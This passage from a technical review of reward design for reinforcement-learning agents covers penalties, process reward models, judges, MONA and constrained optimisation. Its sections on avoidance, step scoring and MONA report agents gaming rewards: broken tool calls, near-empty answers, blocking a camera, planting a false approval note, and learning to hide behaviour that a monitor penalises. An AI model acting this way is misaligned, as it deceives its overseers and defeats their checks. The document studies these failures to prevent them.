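In a controlled comparison after 100 training steps, the penalty of 1/40 raised success from 39.1% to 57.8% in familiar scenes and from 34.4% to 52.3% in new ones. Dupty and colleagues ran each condition only once and give no figures for the penalties of 1/10 and 1/100. The fraction 1/40 also has no special meaning for other tasks. A phone agent with three permitted calls has far fewer chances to be penalised than an agent with 50 steps, so it would probably need a larger penalty per violation.

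### The test on real shell commands

Li and Shi's most realistic test of penalties uses TerminalBench, a benchmark in which every action is a real command in an isolated copy of a computer system. The environment can flag destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty for these commands, five times each:

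| | Outcome plus penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Success rate | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

Violations fell nearly sixfold with the penalty, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. The agent with the penalty also did about three times as much productive work, so the drop was not due to inactivity.

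The penalty's effect on success is much less certain. Li and Shi call the two success rates statistically equal, but five runs with the penalty and five without are too few to show that. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points worse with the penalty to 8 points better. The success rate without the penalty was only 12%, so the penalty could have eliminated nearly all of the agent's successes or increased them substantially.

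The low success rate also makes the drop in violations less impressive. An agent that can hardly ever finish a task may have little to gain from a destructive shortcut, so even a modest penalty may deter it. A more capable agent would have more to gain. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in stronger models but acknowledge that they have not tested this. The remaining rate of 0.66 violations per episode, or about two for every three episodes, is also well above the near-zero rate they report on their own simpler tasks.

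Li and Shi also had to write the rules by hand, and a penalty of this kind doesn't deter harms that nobody thought to list. One result suggests that writing the rules may sometimes take little work. On the chains of file operations, they replaced all the hand-written rules with three general ones, which relied only on the environment's error codes and on labels for whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. Training was almost as efficient as before. A telephone conversation has no such labels, so general rules may not reduce the work there.

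Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent for phone calls and customer service and so has an interest in the method. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent carried out the planning, experiments and writing under the authors' direction. One figure's heading gives three runs per setting, but its caption gives five. These are reasons to replicate the work, which should be feasible because Li and Shi have published their code. None of their tests used live calls.

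### Why a harmless bonus cannot teach a rule

Researchers have long known that extra rewards can go wrong. In one well-known case, an agent that earned a bonus for cycling towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never creates such incentives. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

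$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

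This guarantee also stops the bonus from teaching a rule that the outcome ignores. Suppose the designer gives a potential of −1 to every state after a forbidden call and 0 to all others, including the end of the dispute. With γ = 0.9, a forbidden call followed by one more step and then the end of the dispute produces these rewards:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Discounted to the first step |
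|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the forbidden call | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| The conversation continues | −1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.09 |
| The dispute ends | −1 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.81 |

The sum is zero, so the agent gets the whole penalty back. If the best policy under the outcome reward alone breaks the rule, the best policy with the penalty added will break it too.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other extra reward, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves. A penalty for breaking a path rule is meant to change the best policy, so the designer has to give up the guarantee that the policy stays the same and choose the size of the penalty carefully.

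A potential can still speed up learning, and Ng and colleagues report large reductions in training time. But it would have no effect in GRPO if each rollout got a single undiscounted total, because every rollout from the same start would get the same bonus, and subtracting the group's average would remove it. Li and Shi call their credit for progress in a proof a "potential", but that credit does not cancel, because a failed proof keeps the credit for the goals it closed. Failed rollouts can therefore receive different scores, and the 1999 guarantee does not cover this kind of credit.

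### Taking away future reward

Robotics researchers have tried a cost that adjusts itself to how much the agent stands to earn. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced *constraints as terminations*, in which a violation removes a share δ of the current reward and of all later rewards. The share depends on how serious the violation is:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

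Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the largest share of future reward that exceeding the limit can remove. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by half of $c_i^{\max}$ and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, the robot loses 12.5% of its reward from then on. The simulation continues after a violation, despite the method's name, so the robot can learn how to recover.

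Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for hard constraints, such as knocking a knee against something. For soft constraints, such as torque limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 over the course of training. They applied more than 60 limits to Solo-12, a four-legged robot. These are their results in simulation on flat ground, averaged over four runs:

| Method | Total reward | Time over a torque limit |
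|---|---|---|
| Every constraint hard | 0 | Not applicable |
| End the episode's reward at any violation | 0 | Not applicable |
| N-P3O, an earlier constrained method | 593.2 | 8% |
| Constraints as terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The zeros come from a problem much like the inaction trap. With so many limits, an untrained robot breaks one almost immediately, loses all its reward and can't tell how to improve. Soft constraints leave it some reward to learn from. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues, 2025) later used the method to limit how hard the same type of robot hits the ground, because penalties are hard to tune. Both groups finished training in simulation before putting the policy on a real robot, so the violations during training damaged nothing.

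A version for the phone agent could reduce the value of a refund by a quarter for each action that breaks a rule. The unlawful path contains five such actions, since the fourth call breaks two rules at once and the formula counts only the worst. Its refund would be worth $0.75^5$, or about 0.24. In the terms of the earlier calculation, a deliberate violation changes the expected return from $p$ to $(1-\delta)(p+\Delta)$, so keeping the rule pays when

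$$\delta > \frac{\Delta}{p+\Delta}$$

The return can't fall below zero, so doing nothing never beats trying, and the inaction trap disappears. But deterring a beginner takes a much larger share δ. With Δ = 0.1, δ has to exceed 0.83 for a beginner that wins 2% of its disputes, compared with 0.14 for an agent that wins 60%.

This approach works badly after a refusal, because following the rule then earns nothing, while another call is worth $(1-\delta)\Delta$, which is positive unless δ is 1. A fixed penalty larger than Δ would deter the call, but taking away a quarter of an illegitimate refund would not. The designer would have to make the rule a hard constraint, or reward the agent for handing the case back so that it would lose that reward by calling again. The approach also wouldn't penalize violations in disputes that end without a refund, so groups of failed rollouts would remain as uninformative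 as before.

Combining terminations with ordinary penalties can cause a different problem, as Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out. Suppose a robot earns a task reward $r^+$ and pays a penalty $\kappa\psi$ for using power, where ψ is the power and κ is the penalty's weight. After a violation, its reward becomes

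$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - \kappa\psi) = (1-\delta)r^+ - (1-\delta)\kappa\psi$$

Violating a constraint shrinks the penalty by the same proportion as the reward, and violating a hard constraint cancels the penalty completely. This matters because a robot that exceeds its torque limit tends to use a lot of power at the same time.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the combination gives the robot an incentive to break the limits, but this holds only when future rewards sum to less than zero. If they sum to −2, losing a quarter of them raises the total to −1.5. If the sum is positive, a violation still lowers the robot's total, though the power penalty has less influence than the designer intended. The original method avoids this incentive by assuming that rewards are never negative. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues meet this condition by replacing each penalty with a reward for restraint, such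 as $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where μ is a constant. This reward is never negative and is largest when the robot uses no power.

They tested the result on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, in lunar gravity. Over 5,000 episodes of ten seconds each, it never broke a hard constraint. Soft constraints had mixed effects:

| Limit | Time over the limit with soft constraints | Time over the limit without them |
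|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The speed limit conflicts with the task because some targets are 2.5 metres away, and at 0.25 metres per second the robot needs the full ten seconds to reach them. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accept violations of the limit as an expected result of soft constraints, which discourage an action without ruling it out. Soft constraints may be reasonable for walking slightly too fast, but they would be a poor way to enforce a rule against disclosing someone's account details.

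### Avoidance in live products

The software company Cursor has published two accounts of training on live users, and both involve a choice between acting and holding back. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrated the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability $a$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

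$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $a$ is above 25%. Here doing nothing is often the right choice, and the penalty sets the point at which it becomes so. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The model seems to have dropped mostly suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor could collect the data for each update in one and a half to two hours, and a bad suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment. A phone agent would take much longer to learn the same thing, and its mistakes would do more harm to the people involved.

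Jackson and colleagues report that when Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, it at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other kind is closer to the inaction trap. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but this reward gave the model no reason to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

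The company did not publish Composer's reward values or a controlled test of either fix, and these penalties came from users' reactions rather than rules about forbidden actions. Still, Composer's case shows that a model can learn avoidance from live users even when it has a strong incentive to be useful. A phone agent could similarly learn to hang up on difficult representatives if its designer excluded dropped calls from the training data. Its violation count would fall, and the designer could find out why only by checking how many disputes it pursued.

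## When no exact rule can be written

Every penalty described so far depends on a program that can recognise the forbidden action. But suppose the customer tells the phone agent to "sort out" the 40-dollar charge, and the representative offers either a refund to the customer's card or a 50-dollar credit on the next bill. The agent's four rules permit both. A customer who is about to switch companies has no use for the credit, but the call log may contain no evidence of the planned switch.

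### Where rules stop helping

In Li and Shi's airline tests, general rules made the agent stop acting, but rules from the airline's own policy did not. Neither kind of rule beat outcome-only training on average.

The policy's procedural rules helped because they matched what the task required. An agent can't change a reservation correctly without looking it up first, so giving credit for the lookup encouraged useful work. Other rules limited what a change could contain, for example by forbidding a payment method missing from the customer's profile. These discouraged actions that were bound to fail. The agent's best iterations nearly matched the best ones under the outcome reward alone.

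To close the remaining gap, a rule would have to specify the right permitted change for each customer. Writing that rule would be no easier than doing the task, because the rule would contain the answer.

### Models that score each step

A *process reward model* is a trained model, usually a language model, that scores the individual steps of an attempt. The step labels used to train it can come from people or a language model marking each step as right or wrong. A program can also estimate a step's value by completing the attempt many times from that point. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. This works for algebra but not for a live phone call, which can't be repeated from the same point.

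Implicit process reward models need no step labels, because they learn from the outcomes of whole attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) favour this approach in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* because they consider hand-made and judge-made labels costly, biased and easy to exploit.

The scores can enter the policy update in several ways. Suppose a failed attempt has four steps, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9:

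| How training combines the scores | Reward for the attempt |
|---|---|
| Take the last score | 0.9 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.2 |
| Average the scores, then average the result with the outcome of 0 | 0.35 |

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last score for models that predict eventual success and the lowest score for a model that looks for the first error. All three methods reduce the attempt to one number, so GRPO gives the bad third step as much credit as the good first one.

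*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only to find the first error in a failed attempt. The steps before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0, and training then subtracts the group's average. Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, three of them at the first step and one halfway through. The first half of that last attempt gets an advantage of +0.44 and everything else gets −0.06, so the group still produces an update. On mathematics benchmarks, this method beat both outcome-only training and two earlier ways of using step scores.

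Failed attempts seem to contain something worth saving. In a sample of 3,000, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. Liu, Yu and colleagues also took competition problems that a model had failed 32 times and restarted it from the correct part of each failed attempt. Of the 30 problems in the set, eight went from no successes to at least one. However, the model got 32 new tries from each restart point, so some of those successes may just reflect the many extra attempts.

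### Why training finds the errors

A process reward model can be accurate on ordinary attempts and still be a poor target for training. Suppose good steps score 0.9 and bad steps usually score 0.3, but one rare kind of bad step scores 0.95. If that kind makes up one step in a thousand, it would barely affect the model's measured accuracy. But training raises the probability of whatever scores higher, as with the rule violations that slightly improved the chance of a refund, so the mistaken score makes the rare bad step common.

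Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using only the scores of process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute 43% of the increase to style. One reward model rewarded elaborate but faulty reasoning, while the other rewarded answers with so little content that they contained no errors, which resembles the inaction trap. The problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had few ways to earn a high score through correct reasoning.

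The reward model that encouraged near-empty answers had resisted a different attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the score of faulty reasoning. The search lowered this model's score, but it raised the smallest model's average from 0.24 to 0.95, often with words such as "therefore". Resisting one attack did not show that the model was safe to train on.

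Closing one loophole can also expose another. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the agent failed to solve the problem it was given, then appended a different problem with a correct solution and earned full reward. After the researchers required a single answer with nothing after it, training with a reward model that reasoned about each step produced better results than training on the known correct answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), an agent stopped producing trivial responses but began to put its whole solution into one long step.

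### An exact rule against a judge

Li and Shi tested whether a judge could replace a rule on customer-service tasks where an exact rule existed. The agent and the judge were the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each penalty went to the action that triggered it, without any credit for compliance, and each version had three runs:

| Source of the penalty | Precision | Recall | Violations per episode | Task success |
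|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Judge that changes with the agent | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen judge | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

Recall is the share of violations that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. Li and Shi describe the judge as having about 6% false positives, which here means that about 6% of its flags were wrong, not that it flagged 6% of harmless actions.

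They call the rule decisive in every run, but the numbers don't support that. If the ± figures show the spread across runs, one of the three runs must have ended with roughly 0.9 to 1.0 violations per episode, about as many as with the judge. One fully successful run and two complete failures would also produce a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47. The exact rule did better on average, but three runs this uneven are weak evidence of how much better.

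Li and Shi attribute the judge's failure to its wrong flags, since the frozen judge failed in the same way. That comparison makes it unlikely that changes in the judge caused the failure, but it doesn't establish that the wrong flags did. Adding random false flags to the exact rule at the same rate would test this more directly.

The explanation is plausible, because wrong flags matter more as an agent improves. Suppose a judge raises 100 flags, of which 94 are real violations and 6 are mistakes. If the agent reduces its real violations to 6 and the judge keeps making the same mistakes, half of the flags are wrong. If the judge wrongly flags an action the task requires, the penalty discourages the agent from finishing the task.

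On the airline tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own failures of intent afterward, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the exact rules. A judge that flagged every run would also score 0.63 if 46% of the runs had failed, so the result is hard to interpret without the failure rate.

The same judge did not work as a reward. The agent's training reward went from 0.01 to 0.00 over 20 iterations, while training on outcomes alone reached 0.50. Both experiments used small models that judged themselves, so they don't show how well a stronger, separate judge would do.

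### Judges that improved training

Liu, Wang and colleagues train the judge and the agent together. After each batch, they pair better attempts with worse ones according to the outcome, then train a second model to make the better attempt relatively more probable. An action's step reward is

$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before the update and β is a scaling constant. An action that the second model finds more probable than the agent did gets a positive reward. Training computes separate advantages for steps and outcomes and adds them together.

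On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, this raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% compared with the same algorithm trained on outcomes alone. On a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. In single runs on WebShop, adding the two rewards together before computing advantages gave 81.3%, compared with 89.1% when training kept them separate.

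The gains in conversation were smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports improvements of up to 14% and 48%, but these are increases of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. The larger one raised the score from 6.68 to 7.16. A language model assigned these scores, so part of the gain may come from matching what that model scores highly rather than from better conversation.

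Retraining on fresh outcomes probably makes this judge harder to exploit, since a trick that earns step rewards without completing the task will appear in failed attempts. But the judge learns only from outcomes, so if calling again after a refusal gets refunds, it will learn to reward calling again. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured success but not violations.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, combine a judge with exact checks. They divide each coding task into stages, such as reproducing a bug and repairing it. Code checks whether a stage met its goals where it can, and a language model judges the rest. The reward for each step in a stage is then:

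| | Stage goals met | Stage goals not met |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The judge can therefore never lift a failed attempt above a successful one. A separate program checks for empty or repeated commands and reduces the reward for those steps to −1 or lower. The stage scores apply only to groups in which every attempt fails or at least three quarters succeed, where outcomes provide the least information.

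With this training, a 9-billion-parameter model went from 44.0% to 64.2% on the 500 human-checked bugs of SWE-bench Verified, and a 27-billion-parameter model went from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.1. These gains are measured against the same models before training, so they include whatever the models would have gained from ordinary practice. A shorter comparison, over 30 training steps on software repair, isolates the reward's effect better. Outcome-only GRPO improved at first and then fell back to about its starting level, while the combined reward reached 56.0%.

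When Wang and colleagues removed the exact checks for empty and repeated commands, the result fell to 49.4%. The agent had started running pointless commands that satisfied the judge. With the checks in place, the judge helped even though an audit found errors in 4.84% of the stage rewards. This suggests that a small error rate need not ruin training if the outcome carries more weight than the stage rewards and a program blocks the easiest tricks. The 4.84% is a different measure from the 6% of wrong flags in Li and Shi's test.

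### Approval without hindsight

Some exploits take several steps, each of which looks harmless. Suppose the phone agent persuades one representative to record that a supervisor has approved the refund, and a second representative relies on that note during the next call. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first call with the refund it led to, so the agent learns to plant such notes.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

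$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not affect the training of earlier actions. The refund would reinforce only the step that obtained it, and the false note would earn approval only if the overseer thought it was a good idea in advance.

In one experiment, an agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests it had not seen. In another experiment, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could block a camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment's data, the ordinary agent exploited the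 camera in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none.

The overseer must judge the plan without looking at its results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the agent completed each attempt at a loan task, the exploit returned. This restriction limits what the agent can learn online. If an odd opening question wins refunds from one company, a MONA agent won't learn to ask it unless the overseer sees why it might help. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players, and doubt that MONA could learn such a move.

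MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step, such as code that hard-codes the expected test outputs. In January 2025 its developers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still limited and monitoring should be tried first.

An overseer that is itself a trained model may not guide the agent well enough. In Heath's small pilot, the agent used no exploits under the best such overseer, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments had about a million, so much of the gap may come from too little training.

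### Training, diagnosing and asking

Training on a judge's scores is reasonable when a reliable outcome can correct them. Completing a software repair is a good example, provided that the judge's score can't outweigh the outcome and exact checks catch the simple tricks. Someone should also compare the judge with human labels on the agent's newest attempts, because training changes which mistakes matter.

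When the outcome doesn't show whether the agent met the requirement, as with politeness or pressure on a representative, the judge should be used only for diagnosis. It can choose transcripts for people to read, so a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The transcripts may reveal a pattern that a designer can turn into an exact rule. Keeping the flags out of the reward also keeps them useful, because penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can teach an agent to hide it instead of stopping it.

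The choice between a refund and a credit belongs to the customer. If the agent is 80% sure of the answer and a wrong choice would cost the customer 40 dollars, asking is worthwhile if it causes less than 8 dollars' worth of trouble. Asking before the call is better still, because a program can then check every settlement against an answer such as "only a refund to my card", and the agent no longer needs a judge to guess what the customer meant.

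## Setting limits on violations and adjusting their weight

Even when a program can recognise every violation, the designer has to choose a penalty for each one, and the right penalty changes as the agent learns. In the earlier estimate, a competent phone agent needed a penalty between 0.1 and 1.2 refunds per violation, while no penalty worked for a beginner. A designer can instead state how many violations are tolerable and let training adjust the penalty.

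### The limit and its multiplier

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function alongside the reward and a limit on the expected cost. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. With a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost of an episode and $d$ is the limit. If each violation costs 1, then $d = 0.05$ allows the phone agent an average of five violations per 100 disputes. Each rule can also have its own cost and limit.

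Most algorithms for this problem use the *Lagrangian*, which moves the limit into the objective with a weight λ, the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),\qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Suppose that, for each policy, we choose the λ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest value of $L$ is $J_R$, at λ = 0. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers $L$ without bound. The policy with the highest $L$ under this choice of λ is therefore the one with the highest $J_R$ among those within the limit.

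In practice, training alternates between the two. With λ held still, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the policy update maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, which is just the outcome reward with a penalty of λ per violation. Training then measures the violation rate and changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\right)$$

where η is a step size and $\hat J_C$ is the measured rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". Here are two updates with a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 2:

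| Multiplier before | Violations per episode | Excess over the limit | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.74 |

After the second update, the agent is well within its limit, but the penalty is still about 50% higher than at the start. The multiplier can also rise faster than it can fall. The violation rate can't go below zero, so the multiplier can drop by at most 0.10 per update, while a batch with one violation per episode would raise it by 1.90.

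### Why the multiplier overshoots

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control engineering to explain why the violation rate can swing above and below the limit. The multiplier adds up past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control. It rises as long as the violation rate is above the limit, so it peaks just as the agent first complies. The penalty is then larger than necessary, and the agent becomes too cautious. The multiplier falls until violations climb back to the limit. By then it is too low, and the cycle can repeat.

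The usual convergence proofs are of little use for an agent that learns on live calls, because they assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues point out, the agent may therefore go through many policies that exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Their remedy is *PID control*, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

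$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\partial_k\right)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current excess over the limit, and $I_k$ is the running sum of excesses, which can't fall below zero. $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three constants $K$ sets the strength of one term. In the example above, $K_I$ is 2. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 2$ gives multipliers of 1.10 and 0.68 instead of 0.80 and 0.74, so the penalty rises more in response to the breach and falls faster afterwards. The derivative term can act before any breach. If the rate climbs from 0.01 to 0.04, a $K_D$ of 2 adds 0.06 to the multiplier while the agent is still under its limit.

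Stooke and colleagues tested this on four tasks in which simulated robots move around hazards. They measured strong violation, the total of all excesses over the limit during learning. The proportional term reduced this total in all four tasks for a wide range of $K_I$. A large enough $K_I$ could stop the oscillations without the proportional term, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes from batch to batch, and the robots earned less reward.

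Later results are less encouraging. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In a task with several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of PID settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) that PID multipliers still oscillate because they respond with a delay and are sensitive to their settings. Their more elaborate controller reduced violations by 74% in the best case.

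### Tests on robots and industrial schedules

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older approach that Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the multiplier's slow build-up. It restricts each policy update so that the new policy should nearly meet the limit, using a bound on how far the returns of two similar policies can differ and a slow search for an acceptable step. In 2019 Alex Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Stooke's group later used, and found that simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO. *GUARD*, a 2023 benchmark, also rated Lagrangian methods safest overall, while CPO and its relatives tended to keep rewards high but gave up safety to do so.

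Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the multiplier's value matters. On each of four navigation tasks, they trained agents with 25 different fixed multipliers, ten runs each, to find the value at which the cost met a limit of 25. The best value differed from task to task, with no pattern that would help a designer guess it. Automatic updates matched the best fixed value on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two. But training with automatic updates was riskier, because the agent pursued reward first and came back towards the limit later. With the best fixed multiplier, the agent learned more gradually and cautiously.

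They also compared ordinary updates with a proportional and integral controller:

| Task | Ordinary: best return | Ordinary: time over the limit | Controller: best return | Controller: time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

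These percentages cover only the period after training first reaches the limit, so they leave out the earliest violations, which matter a great deal in live learning. The comparison may also be unfair to the controller, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting for it, with an integral constant of 0.0001, while the ordinary update had a step size of 0.035. Under the paper's formulas, this makes the controller's integral term 350 times slower, which could explain why it never brought the Goal agent down to the limit.

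They suggest that violations during training may not matter much if the designer can pick the best policy afterwards and deploy it. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on live calls the violations have already happened by the time the designer picks a policy.

Robots avoiding obstacles are also an easy case compared with industrial planning, where one decision can rule out others many steps later. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built nine environments for such problems and ran five algorithms on them. Because they knew each problem exactly, they could also calculate the best reward possible with every constraint met. These are results for one of the stronger algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with another standard way of limiting policy updates:

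| Problem | Best possible reward | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | Cost of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Switching power generators | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.19 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 | 19.85 |
| Blending materials | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Factory scheduling | 364 | −12 | 71 |

On the blending problem, all five algorithms earned almost no reward and still broke constraints. Another Lagrangian method, DDPG-Lagrangian, scored −19 on a power-grid planning problem by breaking constraints, with a violation cost of 689,140. The best reward possible within the constraints is −268. So a multiplier does not guarantee a policy that satisfies the constraints, and the algorithm that updates the policy also matters. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to yes-or-no decisions and constraints that interact in complicated ways. The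 phone agent's four rules are much simpler, though nobody can calculate its best policy for comparison.

### Constrained GRPO

These algorithms mostly rely on a second network to predict future rewards and costs. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt the multiplier to GRPO, which has no such network. Their method, Constrained GRPO, works as follows:

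1. The current policy produces a group of rollouts for one task. Each rollout gets a reward $R$ and, for each rule $k$, a cost $C_k$ of 1 if it broke the rule and 0 if it did not. The limit $d_k$ is then the permitted share of rollouts that break the rule.
2. Training normalises the reward and each cost separately within the group, which gives the scores $Z_R$ and $Z_{C_k}$.
3. The advantage of each rollout is $A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{C_k}$, and GRPO's usual clipped update follows.
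4. Training compares the batch's violation rate for each rule with its limit and raises or lowers that rule's weight.

The weights, including the reward's weight $\lambda_R$, add up to 1. One badly broken rule can therefore determine almost the whole update, but its weight can't exceed 1. Since a cost is either 0 or 1, a rollout that breaks a rule six times counts the same as one that breaks it once.

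The order of steps 2 and 3 makes a large difference. The obvious alternative is to combine reward and cost into one number, $S = \lambda_R R - \lambda_C C$, and then normalise it. Subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviation of $S$ gives

$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R \;-\; \frac{\lambda_C\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C$$

so each chosen weight gets multiplied by that signal's standard deviation and divided by $\sigma_S$. Suppose half of the phone agent's rollouts win a refund and 2% break a rule, independently of each other, and both weights are 0.5:

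| Signal | Standard deviation | Effective weight if combined first | Effective weight if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Violation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Combining before normalising makes the refund count about 3.6 times as much as the violation, although the designer gave them equal weight. A refund won by breaking the rule would get an advantage of −0.9, compared with −3.0 if training normalises first.

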